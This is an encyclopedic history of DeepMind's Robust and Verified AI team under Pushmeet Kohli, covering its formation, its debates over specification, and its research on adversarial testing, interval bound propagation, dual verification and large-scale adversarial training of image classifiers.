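# DeepMind's Robust and Verified AI team under Pushmeet Kohli: its formation, research and later history

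## How the team formed and where it stood within DeepMind (2017–2019)

The Robust and Verified AI team was a small research group at DeepMind, Google's London-based artificial intelligence company. Pushmeet Kohli, a computer scientist, joined DeepMind from Microsoft in 2017 and set up the team soon afterwards, according to a 2023 TIME profile. Its members looked for rare failures in neural networks, trained networks to avoid them, and tried to prove mathematically that particular failures could not happen. The team also used other names in these early years, including "Safe and Reliable AI" and "Robust and Verified Deep Learning".

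Outside DeepMind, researchers know the team mostly for its work on proofs. In a keynote for the US standards institute NIST, Aleksander Madry of MIT cited a 2018 paper by team members under the heading of verified robustness. The team also has a place in the history of AI safety because it worked on the failures of existing systems, while others at DeepMind were already working on the dangers of far more capable future ones.

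### The basic ideas

The team's usual illustration of an adversarial example was a photograph of a sloth. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows two pictures that look the same to a person. An image classifier labelled the original a three-toed sloth and the altered version a race car, both with more than 99% confidence. The pictures differ by at most 0.0078 in each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in this research, that is about two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

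Ordinary testing would hardly ever turn up such a picture. Developers normally train a model on one set of data, run it on another and count the mistakes, which measures its average-case performance. Worst-case performance is how well the model does on the most damaging input that the tester allows. The difference is easy to write down. Let ℓ(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as a model with parameters θ does worse on an input x whose correct label is y. Standard training looks for

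min over θ of E[ ℓ(θ, x, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. Robust training, in the form that Madry put on his slides, looks for

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where Δ is the set of allowed changes to the input. For the sloth, Δ would hold every change of at most 0.0078 per pixel, and the model's score on that photograph would be its score on the worst of them.

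Someone has to choose Δ and decide what the model should do inside it. A specification records both choices by stating a property that the system's outputs must have for a given set of inputs. For the sloth, it could require the label "sloth" for every picture within 0.0078 per pixel of the original. Kohli and colleagues took the word from software engineering, where a bug is any behaviour that departs from the specification. They also had in mind properties other than resistance to small changes, such as satisfying safety constraints that rule out catastrophic failures and making predictions that obey the laws of physics.

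Formal verification means proving that a system meets its specification for every input in a given set, including untested ones. Testing every input individually is infeasible. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a small standard data set, has 784 pixels, and if each pixel's value can change by at most two steps in either direction, the digit has up to 5^784 variants, roughly a 1 followed by 548 zeros. Kohli described an alternative in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A room contains infinitely many points, he said, but four walls, a ceiling and a floor enclose them all. A verifier can similarly describe a set of inputs by its boundary, pass that boundary through the network, and determine which outputs are possible. Software researchers call the general method abstract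 interpretation. Kohli thought neural networks were in one respect easier to analyse this way than ordinary programs, because their building blocks are simpler and more uniform.

### Kohli's route to DeepMind

Kohli worked on formal verification before machine learning. As a computer science undergraduate in India, he took a course in automata theory, the mathematics of abstract computing machines, and a good teacher interested him in formal methods. His department then nominated him for an internship at Microsoft Research without telling him. He told Wiblin and Harris that he found out when a researcher in Redmond emailed to ask for an interview a few hours later, at one or two in the morning Indian time. He got the internship and joined what he described as one of the best formal methods teams in the world. He had not planned to do a PhD, but the Microsoft researchers persuaded him, and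 a member of the lab who was leaving for a professorship offered him a PhD position without an application.

Kohli finished his PhD at Oxford Brookes University in 2007. It was on discrete optimisation, which means finding the best choice among a finite but enormous number of combinations. He applied it to computer vision models in which each pixel's label depends on its neighbours. After a postdoctoral position at Cambridge, he went back to Microsoft and stayed for ten years according to Caltech's *Pushmeet Kohli*, or eleven according to Analytics India Magazine's *Pushmeet Kohli On Solving Intelligence at DeepMind for Humanity & Science*. According to Caltech, he worked in Microsoft's laboratories in Seattle, Cambridge and Bangalore, served as technical adviser to its chief research officer, Rick Rashid, and ended as director of research in the Cognition group.

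His projects there ranged over computer graphics, game theory, information retrieval and probabilistic programming. He singled out Kinect, a camera system that tracked the position of a player's body. There, he told Wiblin and Harris, he first thought hard about large learned models of the kind that later dominated the field. He also concluded from applied work that data sets are always biased and that engineers rely on tricks to get past the bias.

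Kohli's earlier career prepared him well for the team's subject, though it was not necessarily leading there. Formal methods provide guarantees that cover every input, and optimisation provides tools for finding the worst one. Kohli himself named optimisation when Wiblin asked which research without a safety label would do most for safety, explaining that his team used it to reduce the risk that a system would depart from its specifications.

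By his own account, Kohli settled on the plan only after arriving at DeepMind. He thought far more work was going on there than at other institutions, and he quickly concluded that techniques this powerful needed stress testing before anyone deployed them in the real world. He said that all the founders supported him, and referred to them by first name as Demis (Hassabis), Shane (Legg) and, in the transcript, "Moose", almost certainly Mustafa Suleyman. Kohli ran the team and was recalling this two years later, in an interview that also served as recruitment. His account fits what followed, since DeepMind gave him the people and by 2019 had also put him in charge of its science programme.

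Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, known as Dj, co-founded the team, according to his biography from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. The earliest full list of members is in the notes to the March 2019 article, where Kohli and colleagues named seven people: Kohli, Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato, Sven Gowal, Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang. They also thanked fourteen collaborators from elsewhere in DeepMind. The list dates from roughly two years after Kohli's arrival, so it does not show which members besides Kohli and Dvijotham were there at the start.

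### Beside the technical AGI safety team

DeepMind's longer-standing safety effort concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could in principle take on any intellectual task. Kohli told TIME in 2023 that Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, had worked on safety "from day zero". Kohli's team worked on the problems of deploying machine learning models in the near term.

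In 2019 Kohli had described his team and the technical AGI safety team as "sister teams" that worked very closely together. He told Wiblin and Harris that the AGI safety team studied extremely hard questions that would come up in a few years, such as whether a very powerful system's aims match those of the people who use it. His own team sometimes used the same methods, but applied them to failures that were already happening. When Wiblin pressed him for problems that only the AGI researchers faced, Kohli gave the example of telling a system what to do. The developer of a system for a narrow domain can do this in a limited language, but an AGI could work on anything, and nobody knows what language would be rich enough to instruct it.

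The AGI side was probably the larger of the two. Jan Leike led its agent alignment team, which was one of three teams in DeepMind's technical AGI group by December 2019, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). Some evidence besides Kohli's word suggests that the two sides were close. His team published *Towards Robust and Verified AI* in March 2019 on the same safety research blog that the AGI researchers used. The article thanks Leike for his contributions. It also thanks Vishal Maini, who had helped write DeepMind's classification of safety problems.

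That scheme grew out of a simpler one in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a set of small simulated worlds for testing learning agents. In each world, the agent tries to maximise a reward it can see, while a hidden performance score measures what the researchers want. If the reward and the score differ, the agent has a specification problem, because it can earn full reward by doing the wrong thing. If they are the same but the agent may still fail, for instance because conditions change or an adversary interferes, the problem is one of robustness. Formal verification was not among the eight problems in the set.

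Pedro Ortega and Maini added a third category, assurance, in the blog's first post. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced the blog on 27 September 2018 and wrote that later posts would broadly fit the framework. The following spring, the *Safe Machine Learning* workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, took its name and structure from the framework. Its organisers defined each category and sorted research problems into it, so the team can be placed within the framework.

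| Category | Meaning | Problems on the workshop's list | The team's part by March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defining the purpose of the system | Reward hacking, side effects, fairness | Small; learning specifications was a hope for later |
| Robustness | Designing the system to withstand perturbations | Adaptation, verification, worst-case robustness, safe exploration | Its main work, on verification and worst-case robustness |
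| Assurance | Monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during operation | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility | Some overlap, through the search for failures before deployment |

Ortega and Maini used "specification" for the unsolved problem of getting a system's purpose right. Kohli's team usually meant a finished statement, such as the one about the sloth, that they could test a system against, train it to meet, or prove that it met. The team mostly worked on what came after the specification problem was solved, while Leike and his colleagues in the AGI group worked on the problem itself, with projects on learning rewards from people and on discouraging agents from causing side effects.

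### Safety as part of the design

Kohli disliked the idea that safety research is a tax imposed on an organisation. He asked Wiblin and Harris to imagine two people setting out to drive around the planet, only one of them wearing a seat belt. The belt would make almost no difference over a single kilometre, but over the whole distance the driver wearing it would be much more likely to finish. If the chance of a crash were one in 100,000 for each kilometre, a one-kilometre trip would almost always end safely, but a trip of 40,000 kilometres, about the length of the Equator, would include at least one crash about a third of the time. Likewise, a company that wants to deploy AI widely and for a long time needs reliable systems to succeed.

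In the interview, Wiblin suggested that nobody employs one set of engineers to build a bridge and another to stop it falling down, because a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. Kohli agreed. In their introduction to the interview, Wiblin and Harris added that Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, had gone further, proposing that if this view is right, the term "AI safety research" should perhaps be retired.

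Kohli described machine learning as a translation service. A developer describes the behaviour they want, usually through examples, and gets back a system that is supposed to behave that way. Because the examples are always a partial description, every practitioner has to ask whether the system has learned the intended behaviour or just memorised the examples. On this view, robustness is the old problem of generalisation in a harder setting, so anyone working on one is also working on the other.

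He was more guarded when Wiblin asked whether it might be wise to hold back some work on capabilities until reliability research had caught up. Kohli said it depended on the context. Anyone deploying a system where lives are at stake ought to understand its behaviour first, he said, but an experiment or a proof of concept could go ahead without that. His seat belt analogy gives a developer a reason to want safety work, but it does not really answer Wiblin's question about whether to slow capabilities work until the safety work is ready.

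Wiblin also wondered whether learned systems fail in a worse way than ordinary software. Windows 98 at least stopped and showed a blue screen, whereas a learned model might carry on doing the wrong thing unnoticed. Kohli rejected this distinction because ordinary programs can also run forever. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, but engineers have good tools that can tell for many real programs. He expected machine learning to develop similarly, with useful partial solutions to a problem that looks impossible to solve in general. He also drew a lesson from software, that developers should never assume a known defect will stay hidden, because an attacker will find it or it will surface by chance.

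### Who writes the specification?

Bridges and seat belts are comfortable examples because everyone recognizes a collapse or a crash. Rohin Shah, who was then at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote a weekly newsletter on AI alignment, doubted that this carries over to advanced AI. He liked the comparison with software and said it had shaped much of his own thinking. But he pointed out in 2019 that although mistakes in a traffic light system can be extremely costly, engineers can probably write down the safety conditions it must obey. He argued that mistakes by a very capable and general AI system would be at least as costly, and that nobody can formally write down what people want from it. He had said much the same about the team's March article, where he saw the question of where the specification would come from as the biggest obstacle to using such methods on powerful systems.

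Shah gave an example in the discussion of how this goes wrong. Students who ask a computer to generate a sorting program often specify only that each item in the output must be smaller than the next, and forget to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, so a formal proof would not rule it out.

Kohli had said something similar. When Wiblin asked whether formal verification would ever be possible for the systems people want to use, he replied that "you can only verify what you can specify", and that deciding what to verify was the more critical problem. Checking a model against its training examples is trivial. Checking how it responds to every small change in an input is harder, but his team was making progress on it. Tasks that people describe to one another in words are harder still. Kohli gave the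 example of telling a friend that a car has four wheels and moves. The friend may point at a child on a four-wheeled scooter, but a short correction is enough because both people share the concepts behind the words. Nobody can assume that a machine shares them. A verifier can check a network against a concept that a developer has written as an equation, but Kohli had no method to offer for concepts without one.

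Kohli and Shah agreed on where the difficulty lies, as Shah acknowledged, but not on how fundamental it is. Kohli saw image classifiers and AGI as part of one family of problems that raise the same questions at an abstract level, though he granted that a language for instructing an AGI was a separate challenge. Shah thought the lack of any formal specification made advanced AI different in kind from the problems engineers had solved before. He guessed that Kohli would disagree but was not sure why.

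Kohli's answer would probably be the last item on the March 2019 list of future work. In that short paragraph, he and his colleagues proposed systems that start from partial human specifications and learn the rest from people's feedback. When a reader asked Shah whether anyone had worked the idea out in more detail, he knew of nothing. With this approach, a proof would show only that a system meets the specification as learned, including any errors in it.

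Later exchanges narrowed the gap on testing but not on proof. In *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* (2021), Quinn Dougherty distinguished three possibilities. People may be able to specify safe AI in a form that a computer can check, only in mathematical or philosophical terms, or never. Formal verification applies only if the first is true, and Dougherty found that even researchers who aim at provably beneficial AI were not counting on it. Shah, who worked at DeepMind by then, agreed that cleanly written safety properties were unlikely to appear. But he was enthusiastic about learning a specification, treating it as good but imperfect, and searching for inputs on which a system violates it. This is very close to the testing half of the work Kohli's team did.

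There is also evidence for Kohli's side, because specification is a problem well before AGI. Madry called the lack of a proper specification the overarching challenge for robustness. His example was image perturbations, where a limit on the size of a change is a convenient stand-in for "looks the same to a person". If images of sloths and race cars already raise the problem, it spans Kohli's whole spectrum, though whether it can be solved at the far end is a separate question. In 2026 Dvijotham was recruiting junior researchers to work on what MATS lists as "the science of specification", and one of the questions he set them was what can and cannot be formally specified.

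## Testing, training and proving: the first research programme (2018–2019)

In their March 2019 article, Kohli and colleagues divided the team's work into testing, training and proving. The papers behind the article mostly came out during 2018, in a different order. The team published its main verification method in March 2018, seven months before its best-known training method, so the three-part programme probably organised work already under way.

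### Why weak attacks flatter a model

Testing, training and proving all concern the same quantity, the worst loss that any allowed change to an input can cause. Calculating it exactly is usually infeasible for a network of realistic size. An attack searches for a damaging change but may miss the worst one, so robust accuracy measured with an attack is either right or too high.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name:

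obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f).

L(θ) is the average loss on the true worst-case inputs, and L̂(θ, f) is the average loss on the inputs that an attack f finds. A model can do well against f because it has few adversarial examples, or because it has many that f misses. Testing on more pictures does not distinguish the two cases, because missed examples always make L̂(θ, f) too low, and averaging over more pictures does not cancel that error.

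The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves the picture a little in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back if it has left the allowed set, and repeats. This fails without a usable gradient. For example, if a defence compresses each picture as a JPEG before classifying it, PGD has no gradient to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist. Uesato and colleagues therefore also used an attack called SPSA, which shifts all the pixels by a small amount in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and estimates the gradient from the difference in loss.

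The researchers tried stronger attacks on five defences. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection in a thousand classes.

| Defence | Data set and allowed change per pixel | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards the training data | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% or less |
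| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 47% or less |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random padding and resizing | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% or less |
| A network that cleans up the picture first | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |

The clean-up network had won a competition in which it faced more than 100 attacks, none designed with knowledge of the defence. Its designers had also tested it with pictures made to fool the undefended classifier. Uesato and colleagues treated the clean-up network and the classifier as one network and ran PGD on the whole, which reduced its accuracy to zero.

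Adversarial training held up against SPSA, which left the model with 51% accuracy, more than PGD did. On only 0.2% of images did SPSA succeed where PGD had failed. Uesato and colleagues called this far from conclusive, since a third attack might do better than both. While they were finishing the DeepMind paper, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published conclusions similar to its broader finding. A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly showed that most papers proposing defences were incorrect.

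### Finding rare failures in agents

An agent that acts in the world is much harder to test than an image classifier, and a single mistake may do serious harm. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, gave the example of a car company that thinks one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company needs a car that averages fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, and random testing cannot establish this without at least 100 million miles of driving. Even an accident-free test of that length would be weak evidence, since a car exactly at the limit would have about a 37% chance of passing it.

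They trained a network to predict the probability that an agent would fail from a given starting situation. A good agent hardly ever fails, which leaves almost nothing to learn from, so they used records of the same agent from earlier in its training, when it failed much more often. To find a failure, a tester draws a batch of starting situations, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new batches until the agent fails.

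The same predictor can help estimate how often the agent fails. If f(x) is the predicted risk of failure in situation x and p(x) is how often x normally occurs, the tester samples situations in proportion to p(x)√f(x), then gives each failure less weight the more its situation was oversampled. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate is still right on average, provided f is never zero where a failure is possible.

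Uesato and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated human body, which failed if it fell over. They evaluated five agents in each setting. The table gives the median number of episodes, or separate runs, before the first failure, and the number needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time.

| Task | Setting | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
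|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the failure rate | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The median speed-up in finding a failure was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Search time fell from 2.7 hours to about a minute for driving and from 77 hours to six minutes for the humanoid. Training the predictor took another five minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid, so the overall gains were 27-fold and 61-fold. The humanoid agent had trained for about 300,000 episodes, and random testing for that many more would still have had more than a 5% chance of finding no failure.

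The method also helped researchers choose between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing.

The method depends on the weaker agents failing in ways that resemble the final agent's failures. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor will steer testing toward the wrong cases, and with a limited number of runs the estimated risk will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggested running random tests alongside, which at worst doubles the testing needed but does not make a very rare new failure any easier to find.

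In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view and, on average, did as well as people. The researchers searched for maze layouts that gave the agents trouble, and found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. According to Kohli and colleagues, random sampling almost never turns up such mazes, and agents kept failing in them even after the researchers removed many of the walls.

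These mazes contained nothing disguised, so the agent's failures are harder to dismiss as something only an attacker would cause than errors on a doctored photograph. The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with quite different architectures. This suggests that the cause was at least partly something the agents shared, such as the mazes they trained on.

### Interval bound propagation

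Testing can reveal a model's failures, but finding none does not prove that none exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) opens with an example. The team ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) from each of ten starting points on an image of a handwritten eight, and a small network still classified it correctly. An exhaustive search of the same allowed changes found a version that the network classified as a two.

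Adversarial training has the same problem, because it lowers the loss on the worst input an attack can find, and another input may have a higher loss. Certified training instead calculates an upper bound on the worst-case loss and trains the network to lower that bound. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a way to calculate the bound with little computation.

IBP starts with an interval for each pixel, from its value minus ε to its value plus ε, where ε is the largest allowed change. Each interval has a centre c and a radius r. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, so the intervals change as follows:

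c becomes Wc + b, and r becomes |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The radius uses |W| because an input's uncertainty widens the output's range whether its weight is positive or negative. The next step is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to the lower and upper ends of an interval gives the new ends. The calculation repeats these steps through the network and finishes with an interval for each class's score. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer.

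A network with two inputs is enough to show both how this works and how it can fall short. Let the inputs be 0.6 and 0.4, each free to move by 0.1, and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5).

The property to prove is that h2 − h1 stays above 0. Before the ReLU, the centres are 0.2 and 0.5, and both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. So h1 lies between 0 and 0.4, h2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the ReLU leaves these bounds unchanged. IBP can therefore guarantee only that h2 − h1 is at least 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which does not prove the property.

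The property is still true. Neither ReLU has any effect in this range, so h2 − h1 is (x1 + x2 − 0.5) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2 − 0.5. Its minimum, at x2 = 0.3, is 0.1. IBP could not prove this because it bounds h1 and h2 separately, although both depend on the same x1. It therefore combined the highest h1, which needs x1 to be 0.7, with the lowest h2, which needs x1 to be 0.5.

A verifier like this is called sound but incomplete. Its bound of −0.1 is correct, since h2 − h1 never falls below it, and a positive bound would have proved the property. A negative bound doesn't settle the question, because the property may be false or the verifier may be too crude to prove it.

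### Making the network fit the bounds

Looseness builds up from layer to layer, and on an ordinary network IBP usually proves very little. Gowal and colleagues made it useful by changing the network. Their training loss was

κ · ℓ(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case scores),

where the worst-case scores combine the lowest possible score for the right class with the highest possible scores for the others. Training began with κ at 1 and ε at 0, which is ordinary training, and gradually moved κ to ½ and ε to its target. Under this pressure, the network settled on weights for which the intervals stay narrow. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, IBP alone gave a verified error of 8.21% for the trained network, and a far more expensive exact solver gave 8.05%.

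Networks trained with IBP adapted to IBP in particular. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP and checked it with three verifiers at ε = 0.3. IBP gave a verified error of 10.68%. CROWN, normally the more precise method, gave 65.26%, and a third method gave 97.77%. All three figures are valid upper limits on the same network's error, so a high verified error can result from a poor match between network and verifier as well as from a fragile network.

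IBP's great advantage was speed. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. The rival certified method, from Eric Wong and colleagues, took two minutes.

IBP training was unstable. Zhang and colleagues found that the very loose bounds at the start made training hard to tune, and that training on the IBP bound alone frequently diverged. Their method, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the inner layers, then works backwards from the output using linear expressions instead. In the two-input example, this backward pass would arrive at 2x2 − 0.5 and give the exact minimum of 0.1. In most of their experiments, they relied on the tighter bound early in training and gradually switched to plain IBP. Gowal and Robert Stanforth of the DeepMind team were co-authors, and Zhang did part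 of the work as an intern at DeepMind.

The table compares verified errors, where lower is better.

| Data set and allowed change | Earlier result | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 2.24% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 7.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 66.94% |

Gowal and colleagues used the exact solver for their figures, while Zhang and colleagues used bounds that take less computation, which puts CROWN-IBP at a slight disadvantage. The last row overstates how well IBP does by itself. Gowal and colleagues told Zhang's group that the result had needed an extra adversarial training term, without which the verified error was 72.91%. That is hardly an improvement on the 73.33% that Zhang and colleagues list for an earlier method from Dvijotham and others, though the gain on MNIST at 0.3 is much more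 convincing.

Training for guarantees also reduced accuracy. The CROWN-IBP network with a verified error of 66.94% misclassified 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Adversarial training did better against actual attacks. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, the best known adversarially trained model had an error of about 53%, compared with 60% for the large IBP network, but its robustness was not proven.

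### Searching for the largest violation

IBP works best on networks trained for it. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) wanted a verifier for networks already trained by any method. They turned verification into a search for the largest violation of the specification. If the largest violation is below zero, the property holds for every input the specification covers.

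In the two-input example, the violation is h1 − h2. Finding its maximum exactly is easy there, but for networks in general the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method can avoid running times that explode in the worst case. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore relaxed it. Let z be the pair of values entering the ReLUs. In the real network z must equal Wx + b, but the relaxed problem lets them differ and charges a price μ for each unit of difference:

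bound(μ) = max over z of [ ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + μ·z ] + max over x of [ −μ·(Wx + b) ].

The terms containing the dual variables μ cancel whenever z equals Wx + b, as it does in any real run of the network. Every real run therefore remains a candidate with its original value, so the relaxed maximum cannot be smaller than the true one, and any choice of μ gives a valid bound. The two maximisations are also separate, and each is easy.

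With μ = (0, 0), the bound on the violation is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so h2 − h1 is at least −0.1, as with IBP. With μ = (−1, 1), the first maximum is 0 and the second is −0.1, so h2 − h1 is at least 0.1, which proves the property. A poor choice such as μ = (1, −1) guarantees only −0.7, which is valid but too weak to prove the property. The algorithm looks for the values of μ that give the tightest bound, and it can stop at any point and still have a valid bound. In a larger network, even the best values may leave a gap between the bound and the true value, so the method is also sound but incomplete.

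For ReLU networks, the method's best bound matches that of an existing linear programming method. Its main contribution was to cover other networks, including those with smooth activation functions, which most exact solvers could not handle. With 300 seconds for each combination of picture and wrong label, its bounds were nearly tight for changes of up to about two steps in 255. At larger changes, methods that trained the network to suit the verifier did better. Dvijotham and colleagues also reported what they believed were the first non-trivial verified bounds on CIFAR-10, though they described the model as rather poor. The paper also went slightly beyond single pictures, for instance by bounding how much error an attacker could cause in the sum of two handwritten digits.

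### The problem of size

The largest network Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 had 230,000 hidden units and up to 17 million parameters. They then trained one with 1.8 million hidden units and 8 million parameters on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. It was the largest network anyone had verified beyond trivial bounds, but the guarantee was very weak. For pixel changes of up to one step in 255, the verified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. The network also misclassified 84% of unaltered pictures, compared with 49% after ordinary training.

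All of these error rates have since been beaten, but the models people want to check have also grown. Kohli and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that verification did not scale easily to networks with hundreds of millions of parameters. A language model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, has a thousand times as many as the ImageNet network.

To deal with scale, they proposed using machine learning for the testing and verification as well. The failure predictor already did this for testing. Machine learning also suits proofs that use the dual method, because any choice of values for the dual variables gives a valid bound. Dvijotham and others had already trained a second network to propose these values. Nobody has to trust the network, because a bad proposal can only make the bound looser.

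## Larger models and wider specifications (2019–2021)

In 2018 the team mostly studied whether slight changes to an image could change the label a small network gave it. Over the next three years, members trained much larger robust networks, wrote a verifier for networks that had not been trained to be verifiable, and worked on properties drawn from physics and language.

### Adversarial training at scale

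In 2020 adversarial training still produced the networks most resistant to actual attacks. Researchers had proposed many variants, but robustness scores had risen slowly for two years. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 networks to see which training choices mattered. They tested the networks against a mixture of strong attacks, mainly on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

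Their baseline, a network with 36 million parameters and standard adversarial training, had a robust accuracy of 50.8%. A network with 186 million parameters reached 52.9%. A different loss, called TRADES, added 1.1 points to the baseline. It has the form

ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in Δ of D( f(x + δ), f(x) ),

where f(x) is the network's prediction, D measures how far two predictions differ, and β sets the balance. The first term rewards accuracy on the original picture and the second rewards consistency around it. Replacing the ReLU with a smoother function added 0.8 points. Averaging the network's weights over recent training steps, a common trick in ordinary training, added 1.4.

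The largest improvement came from adding 500,000 images from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised the baseline to 58.4%. When the researchers selected the images themselves, going from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points, but going to a million lowered it slightly, probably because the later images were less likely to show any of the ten classes.

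A network of 267 million parameters that combined the best choices beat the previous record by 3.5 points without extra training images and by 6.4 points with them. The results also showed, as the team had found in 2018, that weak attacks can overstate a network's robustness. A large network trained with another loss scored 71.08% against 20 steps of PGD, but only 60.63% against the stronger mixture of attacks.

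Extra pictures raised the best network's robust accuracy by almost nine points, so a shortage of data seemed to be holding adversarial training back. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn the dataset because it contained offensive images. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) tried to get more out of the 50,000 training pictures already in CIFAR-10. During adversarial training, robust accuracy eventually starts to fall on new pictures while it keeps rising on the training pictures, a problem called robust overfitting. Altering the training pictures at random is a common remedy for overfitting, but three earlier studies, including the team's own from 2020, had found that alterations beyond simple crops and flips did not help.

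Rebuffi and colleagues found that data augmentation did help if they also averaged the network's weights. Their best method was CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another. CutMix barely changed the network's best score during training, but it prevented the later decline. Averaging could then combine many versions of the network that were about equally good but made different mistakes.

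In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used generated pictures instead of extra real ones. Their generator was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, and it had learned only from CIFAR-10's training set. An ordinary classifier labelled the generated pictures, and the robust network then trained on a mixture of real and generated ones. With 100 million generated pictures, the largest network slightly outperformed the 2020 network that had used extra real pictures.

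Generated pictures helped even though the generator saw no data that was unavailable to the classifier. The researchers argued that new training pictures must differ from the old ones to help, while still resembling real data. When they blended pairs of training pictures, 90% of the blends were closer to a training picture than to a test picture or another blend. Of the diffusion model's pictures, 29% were closest to a training picture and 29% to a test picture. The pictures did not need to be very realistic, since even very blurry samples from a simple statistical fit to each class added 0.9 points. On ImageNet, however, generated pictures added less than a point.

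The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255.

| Work | Pictures beyond the CIFAR-10 training set | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | 57.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 500,000 real | 65.88% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | None (CutMix and weight averaging) | 60.07% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million generated | 63.58% |
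| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | 66.10% |

The two 2021 papers began as a single paper, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, March 2021), which combined CutMix with generated images and reached 64.20%. These papers name DeepMind but not the team, and Gowal is the only author on the 2019 list of members, so counting them as the team's work is an inference.

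Generated data is still part of the best training methods. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, 7.6 points above the 2021 result. The entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), was trained with 300 million synthetic images. RobustBench's leader on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with a hundred classes, used 50 million. The CIFAR-10 runner-up scored higher than the leader under the leaderboard's standard attack, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its design reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

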